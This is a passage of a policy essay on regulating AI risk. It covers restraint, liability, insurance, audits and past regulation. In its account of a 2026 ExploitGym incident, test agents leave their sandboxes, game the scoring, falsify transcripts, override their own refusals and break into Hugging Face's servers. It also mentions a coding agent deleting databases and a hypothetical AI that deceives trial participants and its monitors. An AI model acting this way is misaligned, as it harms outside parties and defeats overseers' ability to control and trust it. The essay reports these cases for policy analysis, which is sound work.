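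The incentives may be better than this when extinction is at stake. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, gives an example in which two countries could build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50%. If the rival does, it's 60%, and if neither country rushes, it eventually falls to 10%. You would rather rush than let the rival rush alone. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so you may well prefer to hold back too.

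For example, if a world led by your country is worth 100, a shared world 70, and extinction zero, then rushing alone is worth 50 (half of 100) and mutual restraint is worth 63 (90% of 70). A country that valued the shared world at only 50 would rush, because restraint would be worth only 45 to it.

In what game theorists call a "stag hunt", each side will cooperate if it expects the other to. Carlsmith warns that in this situation, assuming the rival will cheat can lead the rival to cheat. But he also notes that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless.

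### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent (a model that can take many steps on a computer by itself) must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), intending to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents could install software through a shared service called Artifactory. They used it to leave one another messages and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

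The research group METR, with a researcher from Redwood Research, investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

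Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the hacking. But some had read the ExploitGym research paper, which described a second check on whether an agent had found the flag in the intended way. They kept looking for a way to fool this check, and METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI hadn't used the second check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

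On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on the company's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company also reported the break-in to law enforcement.

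Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent wrote that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorisation, but continued after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated to make it look as though they had run a different command. The falsification was small in scale, but it is a problem for any inspector who relies on such records.

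METR's investigation had limits too. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it marked any omissions important to its conclusions.

OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack. It had software that checks a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it hadn't turned this on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board, but the managers who later dealt with problems in Artifactory didn't know how important this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

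Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects to describing this as machines going rogue. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering, and says talk of autonomous machines lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses the word "rogue" in its title, but also "normal accident", a sociologist's term for failures to be expected in complicated systems. If Khlaaf is right, the case for inspection may be even stronger, because an inspector can check whether a company has enabled its own safeguards much more easily than whether a model has bad intentions.

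The break-in shows that OpenAI could not reliably keep its agents inside a test, and that this failure harmed an outside company. It doesn't show that AI will kill everyone. The agents were trying to pass a test, ran on computers OpenAI could shut down, and did repairable damage. An argument that AI will cause extinction needs further assumptions, such as that future agents will pursue harmful goals for long periods and that people won't be able to stop them. Still, companies are building more capable AI agents every year, so Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, was too dismissive when he told Mounk that the risk of extinction was like the risk of aliens landing tomorrow (*Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*).

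METR has since called for routine independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, which training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedy would work. A law requiring these investigations would be a modest form of audit, and someone who doubts the argument about extinction could support it.

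### Carlsmith's doubts about restraint

Carlsmith argues that making each generation of AI safe takes time, so companies may need to slow down. In his view, anyone who accepts that humanity's survival might depend on slowing down, but rejects any attempt to do so, is in effect saying about those cases that "our plan is to die". He therefore wants society to have the ability to stop AI development, in addition to investigations, even if it never has to use it.

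Carlsmith also considers the harms of delay. Kokotajlo and Barnett counted the people who would die while waiting. Carlsmith adds that something else could destroy civilisation in the meantime, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that safe superintelligence might have prevented. He puts this risk at about 0.1% a year and an individual's risk of death at 0.75% a year. Even if superintelligence would remove both risks, he calculates that delay is worthwhile as long as each year of it reduces the danger from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research should easily achieve this for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

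In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, Bostrom counted only the interests of people alive today and generally found that a delay of more than a few years wasn't worth it. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom assumed too high a death rate (2.5% a year) and that leaving out future generations is a glaring moral omission. But he agrees that delay has downsides. He criticises campaigners who would continue a pause until someone could formally prove AI safe, or who would want one even if the risk were 1% or less and research was barely reducing it.

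Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about regulation within a country. He would ban dangerous steps in AI development until a neutral third party had certified that they met clear safety standards. The company would have to submit a "safety case", a detailed argument that its system is safe, at least as thorough as those required for nuclear power or commercial flight. The regulator wouldn't have to build or own any AI, and companies could still compete and keep their methods secret from one another.

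He is much more doubtful about agreements between countries. Governments can find large data centres, but researchers keep discovering ways to train equally good models with less compute. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a secret project with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Progress might be slower during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments.

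International inspectors might need to see how a new American model works before approving it, and the American government would fear that some of them would pass its secrets to China. A domestic regulator can avoid this problem by hiring staff whom all the companies trust, but no comparable neutral body exists between rival powers. An agreement could instead forbid all new models, but that would block the safe ones too.

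Carlsmith also worries that international restraint might concentrate power or let authoritarian countries catch up with democracies. He still thinks a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years for safety research. He disagrees with campaigners who would give up on that research and work only for a ban.

### AI as normal technology

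In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI does not need exceptional treatment. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They expect AI to spread slowly too, because organisations have to change how they work and won't trust it with important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when sent to buy them would be withdrawn for repair long before anyone let it run a factory.

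The July break-in is awkward for this argument, because nobody at OpenAI had decided to trust the agents with Hugging Face's servers, and the harm happened during the testing that was supposed to come before any such decision. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the main defences against dangerous AI should be better security for the things it might attack, and the break-in gives companies a good reason to invest in it.

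"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further observations all but ruled out an impact. The paper also argues that estimates of AI risk are personal judgements with no solid basis, and that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

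This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats Hinton's 10–20% as a measurement, but a probability we don't know isn't necessarily small. The astronomers could wait for better data because the asteroid was years away, whereas with AI the conclusive evidence might be the disaster itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether competition rewards carelessness. They note that among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did best, while Uber sold its unit and Cruise had its licence revoked and was set to close. If customers and officials punish recklessness in this way, a firm that skips its tests won't earn the 9 shown in the payoff table. But they acknowledge that the self-driving companies' fortunes were partly due to a regulator's power to revoke licences. They also concede that the market worked much less well for social media, because harm is harder to trace to a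 particular product.

In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* responded to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers may justify extraordinary government powers. The paper defines an intervention as extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It doesn't rule out such measures but argues that each needs stronger justification.

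Critics of restricting AI would rather invest in "resilience", the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay people to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA that could be used in a weapon. This would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Restricting access to AI might help for only a few months, until other developers caught up, and each failure would tempt officials to demand more power. These critics ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models or control where researchers may travel.

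Supporters of oversight should be able to answer that question. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept transparency and audits, so the disagreement is mainly over licences, caps and bans. Resilience seems the better policy for attacks that a society can survive, and it would still be useful if the restrictions failed. But a society can recover only if some of it is left, so the argument about final mistakes still stands unless resilience can also prevent them.

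*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay published under the name oliviahelens, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about jobs in 2035. The author thinks AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, and that this matters more than the question of jobs. That may be so, but a technology can change human life enormously and still be possible to control, and they never claimed that a normal technology has small effects.

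Their own position allows for an exception. In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. In September, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research its model Claude was leading. Narayanan replied that handing over tasks is a long way from automating the whole process, and that people would still be needed for the hard-to-specify work in between. But he thought a fully closed loop, in which AI improved itself without human oversight, could end people's control, and he called it a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute.

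People disagree about how close the companies are to this. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR guessed from Anthropic's internal data that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. The technologist Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that each further advance will need much more money and compute. Both could be right, since AI can speed up researchers a lot before it can replace them. A rule against closing the loop might appeal to Narayanan as well as to people who fear extinction, but legislators would first have to answer Lorica's question about the programmer who uses a coding agent.

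## Whether lawsuits and insurance could replace regulators

Most people who oppose AI regulation would still let victims sue. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, and if that reason were strong enough, nobody would need inspectors.

### How liability makes a firm careful

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm to other people. Another round of tests would cost $2 million and lower the chance to 1%. If nobody can sue, the tests earn the company nothing. If the company has to pay for the harm, the tests cut its expected bill from $5 million to $1 million. Testing then leaves it $2 million better off, so it has a financial reason to test even if no regulator requires it.

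The economist Steven Shavell (2008) gives the general version in *Liability for accidents*. A firm spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would cause harm h, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so it faces this same sum and chooses the best level. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the best level, the firm will meet it, because spending slightly less could make it liable for all the harm.

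Negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to unusually dangerous activities such as using explosives. There is a good case for applying strict liability to frontier AI too. Courts then wouldn't have to decide how much testing was reasonable, which even experts dispute. Negligence also lets firms do too much of a risky activity, because a firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Shavell says courts would find it hard to include research and development in a standard of care. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that negligence only requires established safety practices, while strict liability gives companies a reason to look for new ones.

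Both rules need a state, or something like one, to make the loser pay. But a judge who hears a case after an accident has much less control over AI than an agency that licenses every model, so someone who fears bureaucrats can prefer courts without contradicting themselves.

### When courts do better than regulators

Shavell (1983) named four factors in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that the law was right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

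Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability, but they can still know too little. Shavell points out that liability makes use of what victims know. In the July break-in, for example, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. However, victims usually notice only after they have been harmed.

Liability also does little to deter a firm that nobody will sue. Shavell's remedy is to raise the damages when firms sometimes escape liability. If victims can trace a harm to its source only one time in four, a firm that is caught should pay four times the harm. That works when the odds are roughly known and the firm can afford to pay. But some harms have no plausible defendant. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, and OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases something harmful.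 No court would hold Meta liable for that, so Weil thinks open-weight models may need some direct regulation.

People do sue when one victim has suffered an obvious loss. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google. According to *The coverage gap*, the company alleges that Google's AI-written search summaries described a nonexistent lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general, which cost it $25 million in sales in 2024. Air Canada had to honour a discount its customer-service chatbot had made up. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her suit against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with its chatbots. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was responsible.

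AI companies may also be easier to sue than social media companies were. A 1996 law, Section 230, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, but AI companies help create the content themselves, according to a Moody's report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. But even if a million people each lose $20 to a faulty agent, none of them will hire a lawyer unless the lawyer can combine their claims.

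Lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for each dollar that victims receive. But it spends money only when somebody gets hurt, whereas a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. This is a strong argument for liability for thousands of small AI products, but a weak one for frontier models, because a regulator would have few developers to inspect.

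### A disaster larger than the company

Liability's greatest weakness is that the injurer may not have enough money to pay for the harm. Economists call such an injurer "judgment-proof". The table covers a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion whose next model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and it leaves out any insurance.

| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm | Most the company can expect to pay | Share of the risk it bears |
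|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 1% |

In the last row, a safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $500 billion to the world but only $5 billion to the company. If the safeguard cost $20 billion, the company wouldn't buy it, even though the benefit to the world would far exceed the cost. Strict liability and honest judges wouldn't change this, because the company can't lose more than it has.

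The company's executives would presumably prefer not to die in a catastrophe, so their incentive to prevent one is stronger than the table implies. But each has only one life to lose, and a person may risk it for a fortune. The table is also optimistic in one way, since it assumes, as Nozick's scheme did, that a court will still be open and somebody will be left to compensate.

Shavell lists several responses to this problem. Legislatures can require a firm to own a minimum amount of assets before doing something dangerous, make someone who controls the firm liable too, impose safety rules, or threaten people with prison. Most of these are regulation in the sense used here. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators don't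 know enough about the risks and injurers often escape paying for the harm they cause.

### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter the largest disasters. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says that if an AI system killed a million people, the award would bankrupt the company and no plausible insurance policy would cover it. He proposes charging companies for catastrophes that almost happened, while they can still pay.

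His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans and the AI system monitoring it. The drug harms 100 participants, who each suffer a $100,000 loss, for a total of $10 million. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants receives another $20 million in punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's own loss).

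The $2 billion award is probably too small. If only one in ten such deployments ended in a lawsuit like this one, a company would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. By Shavell's rule for injurers who sometimes escape liability, the jury should award ten times as much, or $20 billion for a trial that hurt 100 people.

American courts probably wouldn't allow even the smaller sum. They normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to 1. He thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice, but the limit on the ratio comes from the Constitution, so states can't repeal it.

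A jury would also find it very hard to tell a 0.2% risk from a 0.02% one, and the difference is worth $1.8 billion. Weil replies that regulators must make such estimates too, and before anything has gone wrong, while a jury at least knows how the system failed. He is right about rules that forbid a model outright. But an inspector doesn't need to know the odds of a catastrophe to within a factor of ten to tell a company to switch on monitoring software it already owns, which OpenAI had failed to do in July.

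Robin Hanson, the economist who argued in 2026 against a global limit on AI, has a similar proposal. His blog post *Foom Liability* concerns "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very fast, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. He thinks that for every such disaster there would be many near misses. He would therefore make AI companies strictly liable for certain harms and calculate the damages by the formula

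D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers for legislators to choose, with M above zero and F above one. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
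- it stole other people's property

Suppose M and H are $10 million each and F is 3. The company owes $20 million if none of the eight signs is present and about $131 billion if all of them are. The formula sets higher penalties for closer misses and costs little if AI turns out to be harmless, which is what Hanson wanted from a compromise between people who disagree about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is much more worried than Hanson, said he could see the formula helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

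The lawyers would spend most of their time arguing about N, the number of signs present. With the other numbers unchanged, three signs would cost the company $540 million and five would cost it $4.86 billion. In the July break-in, the agents clearly acted as agents, but OpenAI and Hugging Face could argue for years over whether the monitoring was negligent and whether the deception was intentional.

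Both proposals depend on near misses happening before a disaster. Weil acknowledges this, and adds that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms might do little about large ones. The events of 2026 suggest there will be some warnings. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that Anthropic disclosed in its stock market listing documents that models had been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions". But the case people fear most is an AI system clever enough to wait until it could win, and such a system would give no warning.

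Courts can award near-miss damages only if they can compel companies to hand over their records, since nobody outside OpenAI could otherwise have known how close its agents came to something worse. Weil also wants legislatures to write the rules early, because companies respond to the liability they expect. A judgment from an American court would have little effect on a developer in China, and he doubts that the two countries would agree to enforce each other's judgments.

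### Compulsory insurance

Companies have little reason to insure against a disaster they could never pay for, since the policy would mostly protect other people. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore argues that the law must require insurance. Insurers would charge more for riskier models, so companies would pay for the danger each year instead of escaping liability through bankruptcy. The paper cites evidence from environmental law that firms with too few assets behave as the theory predicts, and that requiring insurance can help. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, strict liability for some harms, and larger punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

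Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or raise enough capital to cover itself, couldn't deploy its model. He admits that this is a hybrid of liability and regulation. In effect, the insurer would issue the licence instead of a licensing office. This could be an improvement, because insurers lose customers if they are too strict and lose money if they are too lax, whereas officials are blamed mostly for being too lax.

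But insurers have a financial stake in a disaster only up to the policy's limit. An insurer that sold $10 billion of cover would bear 0.01% of a $100 trillion loss. And policies of that size aren't for sale. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the paper that the biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that it doesn't exist.

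Many insurers have been trying to cover less AI risk. In 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from their corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* reports that standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to a review of state filings cited in Bloomberg Law.

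Insurers have good reason to be nervous about AI because many claims could arrive at once. Fire insurance works because thousands of houses rarely burn down on the same night. If thousands of companies use the same AI model, one mistake could give all of them a claim at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 connected claims.

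Sellers of insurance against hacking, by contrast, have begun to cover AI explicitly. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that the limits are low, so a company with $5 million of cover might get only $500,000 for an AI claim. Some policies are also written for break-ins, and might not pay for an incident like the one in April 2026, when a coding agent at the firm PocketOS used valid credentials to delete the production databases and their backups in nine seconds.

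A LessWrong post, also called *Foom Liability*, proposes that the most ambitious AI companies worldwide carry insurance against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, which is 200 to 2,000 times Munich Re's limit. Its author at first thought Hanson's scheme amounted to a near-total ban on advanced AI, but came to see it as a modest improvement on a pause. If the law let companies use their own money instead of insurance, a trillion-dollar firm could meet the lower figure but a start-up couldn't, which would give large firms the same advantage that Andreessen dislikes in licences.

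### The nuclear bargain

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws lessons for AI from nuclear power, an example often used by people who want insurance to control a catastrophic risk. In the 1950s private insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents, and companies wouldn't build reactors without cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million. Private insurers provided $60 million of this, and the government promised the other $500 million.

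Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool. If an accident exhausts one plant's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion today. Congress decides whether victims get anything beyond that. The pool gives each owner a reason to care about safety at other plants, and AI companies would benefit from a similar incentive.

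Weil thinks the cap would be a mistake for AI. He argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should bear as much of the risk as possible. With a $16 billion cap, the company in the table would expect to pay at most $160 million for its 1% chance of a $100 trillion disaster, down from $10 billion. The cap makes more sense as a way to compensate victims, who may get more from a large guaranteed fund than from an unlimited claim on a bankrupt firm.

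According to Hindustan Times, some people in the industry have called for the American government to provide a backstop for AI. People who want fewer regulators have reason to be wary of this. Nuclear insurance never replaced regulation, since reactor owners still need a licence and have to admit government inspectors. If the government covered AI disasters without inspecting the companies, the companies would decide how much risk to take and taxpayers would pay for the damage.

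### Private law and private auditors

The economist David Friedman would do without the state altogether. In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), he proposed that people hire competing protection agencies instead of relying on police. If someone steals your television, your agency asks for it back. The thief may have his own agency, and the two could fight, but fighting is expensive, so agencies would agree in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Arbitrators would also compete, and people would buy law much as they buy other services.

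This could plausibly settle a dispute like the one over the July break-in, where the victim is a company that can pay for good protection. For victims who are poor or weak, Friedman points to medieval Iceland, where a victim could transfer his claim to somebody better able to pursue it. A firm could similarly buy a million claims of $20 each and sue.

It's much harder to see how private law would prevent a worldwide catastrophe. An agency that stopped a dangerous training run would protect everyone, including people who had never paid it, so most people would wait for somebody else to pay. Friedman recognised this difficulty with national defence, which he called "the hard problem". A trillion-dollar developer could also hire the strongest agency, or refuse to deal with agencies that wanted to see its safety tests. Others could boycott it, but if they were strong enough to force it to open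 its records and keep insurance, they would be doing a regulator's job.

A more modest idea is for private auditors to do the checking while the state decides which auditors are qualified. California adopted a version of this in SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. An early draft would have rewarded companies for taking part by having courts presume that the developer of a privately certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

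Legislators removed that presumption. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency designates expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. An audit therefore doesn't give a company immunity, but the company also has less reason to pay for one. Auditors may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, and although the fee can't depend on the result, auditors who want to be hired again still have a reason to be lenient.

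A companion law, AB 1405, is stricter with the auditors. From 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws must register, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Auditors can't review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement. The bill's sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", as quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. For now, though, California lets companies decide whether to have an independent audit.

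Insurers could require audits without a new law by refusing to cover developers that hadn't passed one. Hindustan Times notes that insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests, which already work as a sort of audit. But the developers with the most dangerous models are also the ones rich enough to go without insurance, so they could avoid the audits unless a legislature made insurance compulsory.

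## What regulating other dangerous activities did to freedom

Governments inspect airlines, reactors and chemical plants, and they have regulated aircraft for about a century. The effect of these rules on freedom is some evidence of how AI rules would affect it. Most of the well-documented examples are American, so they show what regulators do in a country with independent courts but reveal little about how a dictatorship would use the same powers.

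### Aircraft and airport searches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves every new airliner design, inspects factories and airlines, and licenses pilots and mechanics. Its safety office costs less than $2 billion a year, not counting what the industry spends to comply. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in "Airline safety: Still getting better?" (2024) that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, which means flying became about 39 times safer. Much of the improvement came from better engines and instruments, though regulators often made airlines install them.

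The FAA has also failed badly. It let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Another agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled fares and routes and admitted no new major airlines between 1938 and 1978, much as Stigler would have predicted. Congress then voted to end those controls but kept the safety rules.

The safety rules never required anyone to watch the passengers. That began in 1973, when a wave of hijackings led the FAA to order searches of everyone who boarded, since any passenger might be a hijacker. After the attacks of September 2001, the federal government took over the searches, which now cost more than $10 billion a year, and greatly expanded a secret list of people who may not fly. In 2014 a federal judge ruled that Americans on the list had no adequate way to challenge their inclusion.

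Cheap aircraft also brought more ordinary people under regulation, although it required very little of them. In 2015 the FAA began requiring hobbyists to pay $5 to register any drone heavier than about 250 grams. A court struck the rule down in 2017, but Congress restored it the same year.

### The same drug under two regimes

Cocaine is legal in American hospitals, where surgeons sometimes use it as a local anaesthetic. Federal law puts it in the same category as Adderall, a stimulant that doctors prescribe for attention disorders. The government controls cocaine very differently depending on who has it.

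On the medical side, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) runs the system of registration, record-keeping and inspection that Astral Codex Ten compared to Plan A's chip rules. The post says a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, so the rules can't be adding much to the price. But patients lose some privacy, because pharmacies must enter each sale in a database that doctors throughout the state can consult and that police in some states can search without a warrant.

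Good records didn't prevent the opioid disaster. Between 2006 and 2012, drug companies supplied American pharmacies with about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills, according to DEA data that the Washington Post published in 2019. The companies had reported these shipments to the DEA as the law required, but officials were slow to act on the reports.

Outside medicine, the government enforces drug laws mostly against people rather than firms. American police made nearly 1.9 million drug arrests in 2006, over 80% of them for possession, according to the FBI. For its 2014 report "War Comes Home", the American Civil Liberties Union examined more than 800 deployments of heavily armed police units and found that 62% were searches for drugs. The federal government spends around $40 billion a year on drug control, roughly half of it on treatment and prevention. Prohibition probably makes drugs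 more expensive and keeps some people from trying them, but more than 100,000 Americans still died of overdoses in 2023.

A drug deal has no obvious victim to call the police, since the buyer and the seller both want it. Officers have to look for deals using informants, wiretaps and searches. The medical system needs much less of such policing because most patients can get what they want legally.

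Common ingredients make enforcement harder still. People were making methamphetamine at home from pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine, so since 2006 federal law has required buyers to show identification and sign a log. Home laboratories became much rarer, but Mexican producers switched to other chemicals and kept the market supplied, and people with colds still have to sign the log.

### Thalidomide and the drug lag

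In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better safety data. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe limb defects, and it eventually harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had about 17 known cases, some of them caused by free samples the company had given doctors for what it called trials.

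Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe. But Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the older law, which required proof only of safety. So the episode strongly supports checking that drugs are safe, but it is very weak evidence for requiring proof that they work.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that America's 1962 requirement that drug makers prove their drugs work did more harm than good. The number of new drugs reaching the American market fell from about 40 a year before 1962 to about 16 a year afterwards, and he found little sign that the missing drugs were mostly useless. Some of the fall had other causes. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the productivity of drug research fell about sixfold in America during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had much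 lighter rules.

The pharmacologist William Wardell, who named the American delay the "drug lag", estimated that practolol, a heart drug already on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then found that practolol could damage patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Safer drugs of the same type did save lives, so the delay was still harmful.

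The lag in approving drugs, unlike the harm from a mistaken approval, could be reduced. From 1992, fees from drug companies paid for more reviewers, and typical review times fell from around two years to about one. Developing a drug is still expensive, with estimates that include failures ranging from under $1 billion to $2.6 billion, but companies would have to run some of the trials even without regulation.

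Drug approval restricts patients without placing them under surveillance. A federal appeals court held in 2007 that dying people have no constitutional right to take unapproved drugs, which is a severe limit on a very personal choice. Congress loosened this restriction in 2018, but patients still need a manufacturer willing to provide the drug.

### Nuclear power

In 1973 the American government expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but they have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. This is Jeffrey Heninger's main example in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, founded in 1975, for tightening its rules until new plants cost too much to build.

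Heninger describes the result as no new plants between 1978 and 2023, though he admits in a note that this isn't quite fair. The period runs from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another, and a reactor begun in 1973 opened in 2016. Slower growth in electricity demand after the 1973 oil crisis and more expensive borrowing also contributed, and utilities were cancelling orders well before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The latest two American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion.

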